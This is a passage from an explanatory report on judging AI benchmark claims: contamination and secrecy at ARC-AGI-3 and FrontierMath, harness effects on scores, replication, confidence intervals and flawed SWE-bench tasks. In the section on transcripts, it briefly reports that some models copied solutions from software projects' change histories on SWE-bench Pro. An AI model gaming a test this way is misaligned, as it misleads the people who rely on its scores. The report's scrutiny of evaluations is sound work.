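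**Regular replacement.** ARC Prize aims to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year, replacing old questions as they become more exposed. This is expensive, since ARC Prize had to test 414 candidate games on 486 people to arrive at 135. It also makes progress harder to track over time, because scores on different versions can't be compared directly. Even a yearly replacement may come too late. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% at its release in March 2026 to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness in September, which left this version little to measure well before a replacement was due.

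**Items made after the training cutoff.** A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer added no more training data. Questions written after that date can't have been in the data, so new exam papers and competition problems are useful even when they are public. However, the tester has to rely on the developer for the date and needs to ask whether it also covers any later rounds of training. If the system can search the web, the cutoff offers no protection.

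A new test question can also be answerable from older published work. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a research-level maths problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has also built a test with no answer key to leak. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 unsolved mathematical problems written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The translation into Lean is the weak point. Fifty of the statements come mostly ready-made from a Google project, but an AI translated the other 18, and Epoch warns that errors may remain. The method also works only in fields where a machine can check the answer, and problems that mathematicians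 have failed to solve can't show whether a system matches an ordinary adult.

### The public–private gap as a leak detector

A tester can look for contamination by comparing scores on the public and private items. Training on the public items raises the public score but mostly not the private one, although the private score also rises if the private items leak. ARC Prize tracks the difference between the two scores over time and uses it in deciding whether to accept a new score from an open-source submission. The difference it expects depends on the version of the benchmark.

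| Benchmark | Where ARC Prize expects the higher score | Largest difference it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public set | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private set | 15 points |

The last row conflicts with ARC Prize's own paper. In the April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize calls the public set "materially easier than the private set" and says it made the public games easier on purpose, for both people and AI. In its current policy, revised after Astra's release, it says "the public demo is harder than the Semi-Private set". ARC Prize probably changed its assessment, though the policy gives no reason. Both statements could still be true, because the paper is about all 110 private games and the policy is about only 55 of them. But the fully private half would then have to be much harder than the semi-private half, and ARC Prize describes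 no such difference.

The conflict matters because the meaning of a gap between scores depends on which set of games is harder. Suppose a system scores 70% on the public games and 60% on the semi-private ones. If the public games are easier, a system that was never trained on them would show this gap. If they are harder, the system should have scored lower on them, so its higher score suggests that someone trained it on the public games. The acceptance rule would not catch this, because it depends only on the size of the difference, and 10 points is within the limit.

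The policy's general warning sign also fails for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize writes that a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores can mean that the semi-private set is becoming exposed. That holds for ARC-AGI-1, where the semi-private score starts out lower and a leak would push it up towards the public score. On ARC-AGI-3, if the semi-private games are the easier ones, a leak would widen the gap. For example, a system that scores 50% on the public games and 60% on the semi-private ones might rise to 70% on the latter, doubling the gap from 10 points to 20.

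To interpret a gap, a tester therefore needs to know how large it would be without contamination. One baseline is the average result of first-time human players on each set. This would show which set is harder for people, though AI systems may find different games hard. Older models could provide another baseline if their training ended before the public games appeared. This doesn't work for ARC-AGI-3, because the best model at launch scored 0.5%, far too low to reveal a difference between the sets.

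The gap between public and semi-private scores has a similar problem near 100%. If a system's public score rises from 90% to 99% and its semi-private score rises from 80% to 98%, the gap shrinks from ten points to one without any leak. Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, so its public score could be at most a tenth of a point higher. ARC Prize's announcement gives only the semi-private scores, so a reader can't calculate the gap from it.

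Dense synthetic training is the hardest case because it can raise both scores together. A normal gap between them is then not evidence that the system can handle an unfamiliar task.

### Who owns the questions and who can see them

A test can be secret from the public but not from a company whose models it measures. One example is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of several hundred difficult maths problems. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI received the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the collection, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else.

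Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose its role. Epoch received that permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3 and its record score on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

Epoch said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material, according to a statement quoted in the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. OpenAI employees had publicly described the benchmark as "strongly held out". Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its o3 result accurately. But The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that he said Epoch "can't vouch for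 it" before running its own test on held-out problems.

Access to the test questions can inflate a score even if the developer keeps its promise not to train on them. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, and each has an even chance of solving any given problem. If the company tries all ten on 28 problems, the best will typically solve about 18, or 64%. If the company releases that version and quotes its score, the figure overstates the model's ability by about 14 points, because the version would solve only about 50% of problems that weren't used to choose it.

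Before FrontierMath was revised in June 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the three lower tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions. The other 20 were held out, and OpenAI had not seen them. Epoch AI compared how two OpenAI models did on the 28 problems and on the 20 held-out ones. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

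| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solution | Solved where Epoch held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch AI concluded from the first row that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", which is correct but isn't evidence that there was none. If the two groups of problems were equally hard for GPT-5.2 Pro, a difference this extreme would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems may be easier for these models, which could hide a modest benefit from access in the first column.

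The difference for the lower tiers is in the opposite direction, and Epoch AI notes that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant. With only 53 problems in the held-out group, the 10-point difference has a 95% interval from about −5 to +25 points, so the data are compatible with either no advantage from access or a large one. OpenAI had the text of those 53 problems too, so it could have paid mathematicians to solve them. Holding back the problems themselves, as Epoch did with 20 in Tier 4, is safer than holding back only the solutions.

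OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the revised benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch also has a separate collection of unsolved problems, described in its *FrontierMath*. It sells access to the programs that check solutions to these problems, and commits to offering that access uniformly and never exclusively. Equal access doesn't keep anything secret, but it prevents any company from getting an advantage that its rivals can't buy.

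### What secrecy costs

Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from finding errors in them. Only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, and Epoch's June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of the whole collection. Secrecy also hides how a model's results vary across questions. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes, ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results for the 25 public games but only overall scores for the other 110. Readers can't tell whether Astra scored 62.7% by doing moderately well on most games or by solving some perfectly and failing completely on others.

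A published sample helps people check the format and the quality of the writing. It is a fair guide to the hidden items only if the tester chose it at random. ARC Prize, for example, deliberately chose public games that don't represent the private ones.

Testers can also publish a commitment hash. Before the test, the tester puts the questions, the answer key and a long random string into one file and runs it through a standard function that turns it into a short code. The tester publishes the code and keeps the file secret. Changing one character of the file would produce a different code, and nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the questions. The random string stops people from guessing a short question and checking the guess against the code. When the tester releases the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the questions and answers are the ones fixed at the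 start. The code doesn't show that the answers were right or that nobody had leaked them.

Releasing the questions after they are retired lets outsiders check them for mistakes and search public sources for near copies. But if the questions are replaced yearly, the release could come a year after the claim makes headlines.

In the meantime, outside experts can inspect private items under a confidentiality agreement. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its methods and data security, but they don't check every result. Checking a few items would take them little time. If a third of a large private set were faulty, a reviewer who examined ten random items and could recognise a faulty one would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one.

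## Testing how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games

A system may be able to answer a history question it has never seen by using what it learned in training. To find out whether it can learn something new, a tester has to give it a task that its knowledge doesn't cover and measure how much experience the system needs to master it. ARC-AGI-3 is the most complete existing test of this kind.

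### What a player sees

Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Players know which actions are available, but not what the actions do, what the shapes stand for or how to win. The prompt for AI models in *ARC-AGI-3* begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest of the prompt covers only how to submit a move and what carries over to the next turn.

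In ls20, one of the public games, the player carries a symbol to a goal. Going by the descriptions in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player has to work out that the symbol must match a target, that certain markers rotate or recolour it, that energy is limited and that each refuelling station works only once.

Each game starts with a tutorial level that random play sometimes completes. Later levels combine its rules with new ones, so a player who passed an early level by luck will probably get stuck. To rule out lucky wins, ARC Prize ran up to a million random moves on each game and required that they beat no level after the tutorial. The public games have six to ten levels each. The games require only what ARC Prize calls core knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide, and they avoid letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go".

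Official scores for commercial models come from the 55 semi-private games, not the 25 public ones.

### From moves to a score

For each level that a system finishes, the tester divides the human baseline *h*, a number of actions, by the number *a* that the system used, and squares the result:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Without squaring the ratio, 40 actions would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous to systems that rely on trial and error. The formula counts only moves in the game, so it measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computing it uses. A system can think for an hour or run a program between moves without lowering its score.

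The 115% limit prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115%.)

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* weights each level of a game by its number, so later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15 and the last level is worth a third of the score. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, so a system that finishes only the first four of five levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

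Very different performances can produce the same score. A system would score 62.7%, Astra's result in the Standard harness, if it finished every level of every game with about 26% more actions than the baseline. It would get about the same score by playing 63% of the games perfectly and finishing no levels in the rest.

Another figure in ARC Prize's post suggests that Astra's Standard runs were closer to the second pattern. Across all reasoning settings and both the public and semi-private games, there were 167 cases in which Astra solved the same game at the same setting in both harnesses. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six settings, that is 35% of 480 cases. Astra solved nearly everything in the Provider Adapter harness, so it must have left most games unfinished in the Standard harness. The 35% covers all six settings, though, and Astra probably finished more games at the highest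 one.

A system can score 100% even if it falls short of the baseline on one level, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says this score means that the AI matched or beat the baseline on every level. In a five-level game, a system that scores 115% on each of the first four levels needs only 70% on the last for a full score, so it can use about 20% more actions than the baseline there.

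To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline on a level. The system then earns nothing on later levels either, because it can't reach them without finishing the current one. Suppose a system needs six times the baseline on the second of five levels and matches it on the others. It would score 87% without the cutoff and 6.7% with it. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible because such a slow level would earn almost nothing anyway, but it doesn't report how often the cutoff stops a system that would have gone on to master the game.

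### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people from a panel of about ten finished every level of each game on their first attempt. Nobody has shown that any one person could solve them all, since participants attempted only about nine games each. ARC Prize's published table for the 25 public games lists 342 plays, and players solved the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players of r11l solved it, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

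The 42% probably understates what these people could have done. ARC Prize paid them a fixed fee of $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game solved, so it made sense to abandon a hard game and try another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20 minutes.

The action baseline for a level is the median result among the people who finished it. If an even number finished, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle results. Until April 2026, it used the second-best result instead of the median. Because the baseline leaves out people who didn't finish, the "median human" on late levels is someone who was good at that particular game. Six of the 12 people who started tr87 completed its last level, so the baseline there is the fourth-best result. Only two of 12 people finished the last level of sp80, so the baseline there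 is the slower of their two results.

An average member of the public would score well below 100% as a result. Five of the public games had exactly ten players, and ARC Prize lists how many levels each of them finished. The limit for unfinished levels gives the highest score each player could have received. These maximum scores average 67%, ranging from 44% on ka59 to 100% on r11l. Slow play would have made the actual average lower. Five public games are too few for a reliable human average, and the semi-private games may differ in difficulty. Even so, 62.7% may be close to an ordinary first-time player's score.

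The participants had varied jobs and levels of education, but all of them came to one testing centre in San Francisco. They were not the demographically representative sample that Burnell and colleagues recommend.

### Results from March to November 2026

The best model scored 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and later that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September ARC Prize published the following results for Astra, where reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

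| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

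The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort did. Even with no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, more effort generally raised the score, although "low" did worse than "none", and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. More effort also tended to make a run cheaper, probably because more reasoning reduces the number of moves needed, and each move is a paid request.

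Each figure comes from a single run, since ARC Prize's policy is not to average several. The gap between 99.9% and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter column is therefore no evidence that "high" works better than "max". The number of games also limits precision. If Astra gets either full marks or zero on each game, its score of 62.7% on 55 games has a margin of error of about 13 points either way as an estimate of its score on similar new games. At 99.9%, Astra must have finished every level, because missing the last level of even one ten-level game would have lowered the score by a third of a point. Even after solving all 55 games, it could still fail on up to about 5% of similar games.

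Astra is also expensive compared with people. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid participants about $13 per attempted game, not counting bonuses. All 12 runs in the table cost more than the $10,000 per run that ARC Prize's testing policy allows.

Astra needed far fewer actions than people, however. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that AI systems would need more moves than people. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. If that is right, counting actions does little to distinguish the best systems from people, and the main question is which games a system fails to understand at all.

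Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* listed these scores by late November 2026:

| Model | Company | Listed | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 17 November | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 13 October | 97.46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 29 September | 96.37% |

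The list doesn't identify the harness used, but its figure for Astra is 99.95%, so the others are probably Provider Adapter scores too. If Astra's 99.9% proves AGI, then models from Google and Anthropic have also reached it. The benchmark still separates weaker systems that score similarly on older puzzles. For example, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 but 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3.

### What each harness keeps between moves

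Playing a game takes many separate requests to the model, and the two harnesses differ in what they pass from one request to the next.

1. The model receives the current board, works through the problem in hidden reasoning, and sends a visible reply that contains a move and any notes it wants to keep.
2. The harness makes the move in the game and receives the new board.
3. In the Standard harness, the model then gets the new board and its visible notes, but its hidden reasoning is gone. In the Provider Adapter harness, it gets its hidden reasoning back as well.
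4. When the conversation gets long, the Provider Adapter harness uses compaction, which condenses older material so that the model can keep using it.

Suppose a model has considered four explanations for why a door opened and ruled out three. If the model notes only "door opens after key 2", the Standard harness loses the three failed explanations, and the model may use moves testing them again. Careful notes would include them. Astra's notes are unusually dense. ARC Prize reproduces one, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, what they are carrying and the direction they are facing.

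OpenAI had pressed for these features before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a public game, cd82, with retained reasoning and compaction. No leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, although eight of 11 people had solved the whole game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the model's overall score at 38.3% with the two settings, compared with an official score of 7.8%. That increase is nearly fivefold, while OpenAI's title claims a threefold one, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games.

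### Which harness tests the claim

ARC Prize expects a future AGI to master the Standard harness, and argues that this harness provides all the necessary information and puts every company's model under the same conditions. Deciding what is worth writing down can also be seen as part of intelligence. The Standard harness is also easier to check because anyone can read the model's notes, while even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter harness retains.

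One argument for the Provider Adapter harness is that the human participants remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, while a model in the Standard harness is more like a player who forgets everything after each move except what is written on a card. Another is that the two settings contain no knowledge of the games. Chollet said that general-purpose settings are fair if the provider didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and makes them available to all its API users. He accepted that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost clearly.

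Neither harness reproduces the human conditions exactly. The human participants could use their memory but had no scratch pad. The Standard harness gives a model a scratch pad but no such memory. The Provider Adapter harness gives it both, and its record of its earlier reasoning is more exact than a person's would be.

The Provider Adapter harness is the better test of a claim that Astra as sold is AGI. That claim covers the whole system, including the software that preserves its reasoning, so it would be odd to refute it by switching off something customers can use. The Standard harness is better for comparing models or testing a claim about the model alone. The evidence for that narrower claim is much weaker, since Astra probably left many games unfinished.

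### Harnesses that do part of the work

Retaining a model's own reasoning is very different from giving it a strategy. ARC Prize deliberately built as much human intelligence as it could into one harness on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The harness scored 95.3% on the public games, but that score is weak evidence of any AI model's intelligence.

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, is a harder case. It contains no solutions, but it requires the model to work like a careful experimenter:

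1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness checks the program against every move made so far.
3. The model searches for a plan inside the program, where trial moves don't count as actions.
4. The harness carries out the plan and stops at the first wrong prediction.

Zeng and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the 25 public games. It scored 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in Schema, where it finished all 183 levels with 57% as many actions as the baseline. They conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments and need the right harness to apply that ability.

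A stronger model seems to need less of this help. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared several harnesses. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort could use code but didn't have to write or check a program of the game, and it finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the baseline. The three methods named in the title were therefore unnecessary for solving the public games, although the version with checking still scored higher. This suggests that most of the skill came from the model.

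Both experiments used only public games, and Rodionov limits his conclusion to them because GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did. Results on hidden games can be much worse. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes an agent that finished 143 of the 183 public levels but scored only 16.53 on the hidden games of the ARC Prize contest. Time may explain part of the difference, since the contest allows nine hours on a single graphics processor and the agent had needed 8.2 hours for the public games.

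Banwait also gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 as a table of numbers, and it failed after 200 to 300 actions. When given a picture instead, the same model completed the level in 12 to 24 actions, against a human baseline of about 10. He ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence. If the result holds up, some failures on ARC-AGI-3 come from misreading the board rather than from being unable to learn the game.

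### Does the skill carry over to other games?

Opus 5's results were an early sign that gains on ARC-AGI-3 might be narrower than they look. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, earlier models were developed before the format became public, so Anthropic could practise on similar games when those models' developers could not. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on the test games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on the genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

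Astra has done better on a different kind of game. DiG-bench, published in August 2026, represents its games as short strings of letters, numbers and symbols, and the player has to discover the rules and winning conditions. Zeng and colleagues ran Astra on the 21 public games with a basic harness. It won 19 at maximum effort, 16 at high effort and 11 at medium effort. Its success on games without coloured grids makes it less likely that practice on ARC-like games explains its whole score. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval for 19 wins out of 21 is about 71% to 97%. At least one person had also solved each game on a first attempt.

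ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity or open-endedness of the real world. The games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who sees a switch open a door can therefore rely on it, but a doctor can't conclude that a drug works because one patient recovered after taking it. The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, so even a perfect score isn't evidence that a system can learn a skill that takes people months.

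## Having the result repeated by others

All the official ARC-AGI-3 scores come from one organisation, which ran each model once at each setting. Luck, a software bug, a faulty test item or an unreported setting could make any of these scores misleading. Replication means that someone with no stake in the result obtains it again. How much this strengthens the evidence depends on what they change from the original test.

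### Same items, new items or a different test

| What the outside party does | What agreement makes unlikely | What could still be wrong | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the same items again | A misreported score or undisclosed help | Leaked items, wrong answer keys | The items, model version, harness code, reasoning effort, tools, budget, number of attempts and full transcripts |
| Runs new items of the same design | Memorised answers, a lucky choice of items | Training on the format, flaws in the design | The same settings, plus how the designers wrote the items and matched their difficulty |
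| Uses another team's test of the same ability | Skill at only one format, one team's design errors | Gaps that both tests share | The same settings, plus each test's version, scoring rule and definition of the ability |

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, repeated OpenAI's test of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, in which a model has to change real software so that it passes hidden checks. CAIS ran the model on the same items in OpenAI's own coding agent to validate its setup. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that this run reproduced OpenAI's figures, which is good evidence that OpenAI reported them accurately.

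OpenAI and ARC Prize both report that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but both figures probably come from a single run by ARC Prize, because OpenAI isn't supposed to hold the semi-private games. This fits with the report by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which is what ARC Prize measured at a different effort setting.

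OpenAI's announcements of two older models, o3 and o3-mini, each gave two FrontierMath scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. When Epoch AI tested o3-mini at high effort, it got 11%, well below the higher score. A member of Epoch AI's team doubted that any public version could reach the higher score, in a comment reproduced in the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing or a different subset of the problems. Outsiders could not tell which without knowing OpenAI's settings.

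OpenAI itself tested Astra on new items for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100% on the original version and 39.0% on a second version, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, with 20 flaws from the previous three months. The drop doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, because the new flaws may be harder and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. To separate memory from difficulty, OpenAI would have needed a comparison group, such as human experts who tried both sets.

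A different test can also measure something harder than the original did. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems have known answers. But Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that it solved only two of their 68 unsolved problems, or 3%, with a budget of $300 per problem. The two scores don't conflict. They suggest that Astra is far better at solving hard problems with known answers than at solving open ones on that budget.

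Even the version of a test can affect the result. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of a composite index by the research firm Artificial Analysis, just above GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra level with Fable 5.1 and six points ahead of Sol. A change in the index is a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement in Astra.

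Epoch AI sets a good example by publishing its full settings for FrontierMath. It gives the prompt, the code, the software libraries with their version numbers, the limit of one million tokens (short chunks of text) per problem, and the rule that a model must answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. Such limits can greatly affect scores. Sol scored 5.5% on the new ExploitBench items with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

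Reports of an AI system's successes can easily leave out the number of attempts. OpenAI acknowledged trying other major problems without success but didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Ten successes in 12 attempts would be much stronger evidence than ten in 1,000.

Transcripts show how a model got its answers, which a score alone does not. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

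### Who counts as independent

An evaluator is independent if the developer can't influence what it tests, how it scores or whether it publishes. To judge that, a reader needs to know who funds the evaluator, who gives it access to the model, who can block or delay a result, and whether its staff have a personal interest in the outcome.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* includes rules on conflicts of interest. The foundation accepts money and free computing from AI laboratories, but it publishes the names of all its donors and gives them no say in testing and no privileged access to hidden games. Board members and staff must disclose shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at any laboratory whose models ARC Prize tests. Anyone with such an interest must stay out of decisions about testing that laboratory or publishing its results.

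The policy also requires ARC Prize to publish within 30 days of a new model's public release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. Sponsors can't extend the deadline, so a company can't suppress a bad score. But ARC Prize could still publish a good score on launch day and a bad one four weeks later, when fewer people are paying attention. Nothing suggests that it has done so, though a fixed publication day would prevent it.

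Since ARC Prize's academic panel doesn't review every result, readers can't assume that an outsider has checked a particular score, such as Astra's.

ARC Prize also depends on companies for access to models before release. OpenAI's launch page includes praise for Astra from Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI. Evaluators would be easier to trust if they didn't appear in advertising for products they test, though the praise isn't evidence that either organisation altered a result. ARC Prize's policy has no rule about appearing in such advertising.

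OpenAI can't stop Epoch AI from publishing a poor FrontierMath score, but it has an advantage on the benchmark because it can see many of the problems.

### How far a single run can be trusted

Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 43 problems. Suppose a model solves 42 of them in one run, a success rate of *p* = 97.7%. Wilson's method gives a confidence interval that works even this close to 100%. With *n* problems and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

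(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 42 of 43, this gives 93.8% plus or minus 5.8 points, or about 88% to 99.6%. So a model that missed one problem could have a true success rate below 90% on problems of this kind.

Astra's score of 97.6% on Tier 4 probably means it solved 40 of 41 problems. Epoch AI has made two Tier 4 problems public and normally scores models on the rest, and 42 of all 43 would round to 97.7%. The 95% confidence interval for 40 of 41 is about 87% to 99.6%.

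Running the same problems again doesn't necessarily narrow this interval much, because a model may fail on the same ones each time. For example, OpenAI reported that Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. If Sol had the same chance of solving every task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. It solved only 68.7%, so most of its failures were on tasks it failed every time. Testing it on new tasks would be more informative than a fifth attempt at the same ones.

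Repeated runs can still show how much a score varies by chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through the web app and one through the API. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four of them in both. Some of that variation may come from the different setups.

A repeated test can also give a different score by chance. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 43 problems, two honest runs can easily differ by five problems, or about 12 percentage points. An outside score ten points below the developer's would therefore be weak evidence of misreporting. The two parties should agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a failed replication.

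### Picking the best of several runs

Some scores count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. GPT-5 Pro's score rose from 13% to 17%, or eight problems, when its two runs were combined this way. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 46% of problems at least once in 32 runs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 29% in a single run. These two figures can't show which model is better. A score over 32 attempts is also a poor guide to everyday use, because a user without the answer key can't tell which of 32 answers is right.

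Choosing the best of several settings is harder to spot. OpenAI states on its launch page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Suppose the pass mark is 85% on a test of 100 questions, and a model has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly, whatever the effort setting. It has about a 13% chance of reaching the pass mark in one run. If the developer tries six settings and reports the best score, the chance rises to about 56%.

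A developer can avoid this by choosing the setting on practice questions and then running the real test once, or by rerunning the setting that scored highest and counting only the new result. The new score will stay high if higher effort really helps, but will usually fall if the first score was lucky.

ARC Prize published all 12 of Astra's semi-private scores, so readers can see how much difference it made to report the best one. The six runs in the Provider Adapter harness averaged 98.3%, only 1.6 points below the reported best.

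### When the test is wrong

An outside party that reruns a faulty test will get the same faulty result. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, was a standard coding benchmark until OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. One test failed many correct solutions because it required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions.

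That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A system that solved every other problem would score about 84%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible, and it saw signs that the model had learned details of the benchmark in training. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more contamination rather than more skill.

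OpenAI audited problems that its own model often failed, and it had an interest in finding fault with them. Auditing these problems would find tests that reject correct answers but mostly miss tests that accept wrong ones. The 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the other 362 problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

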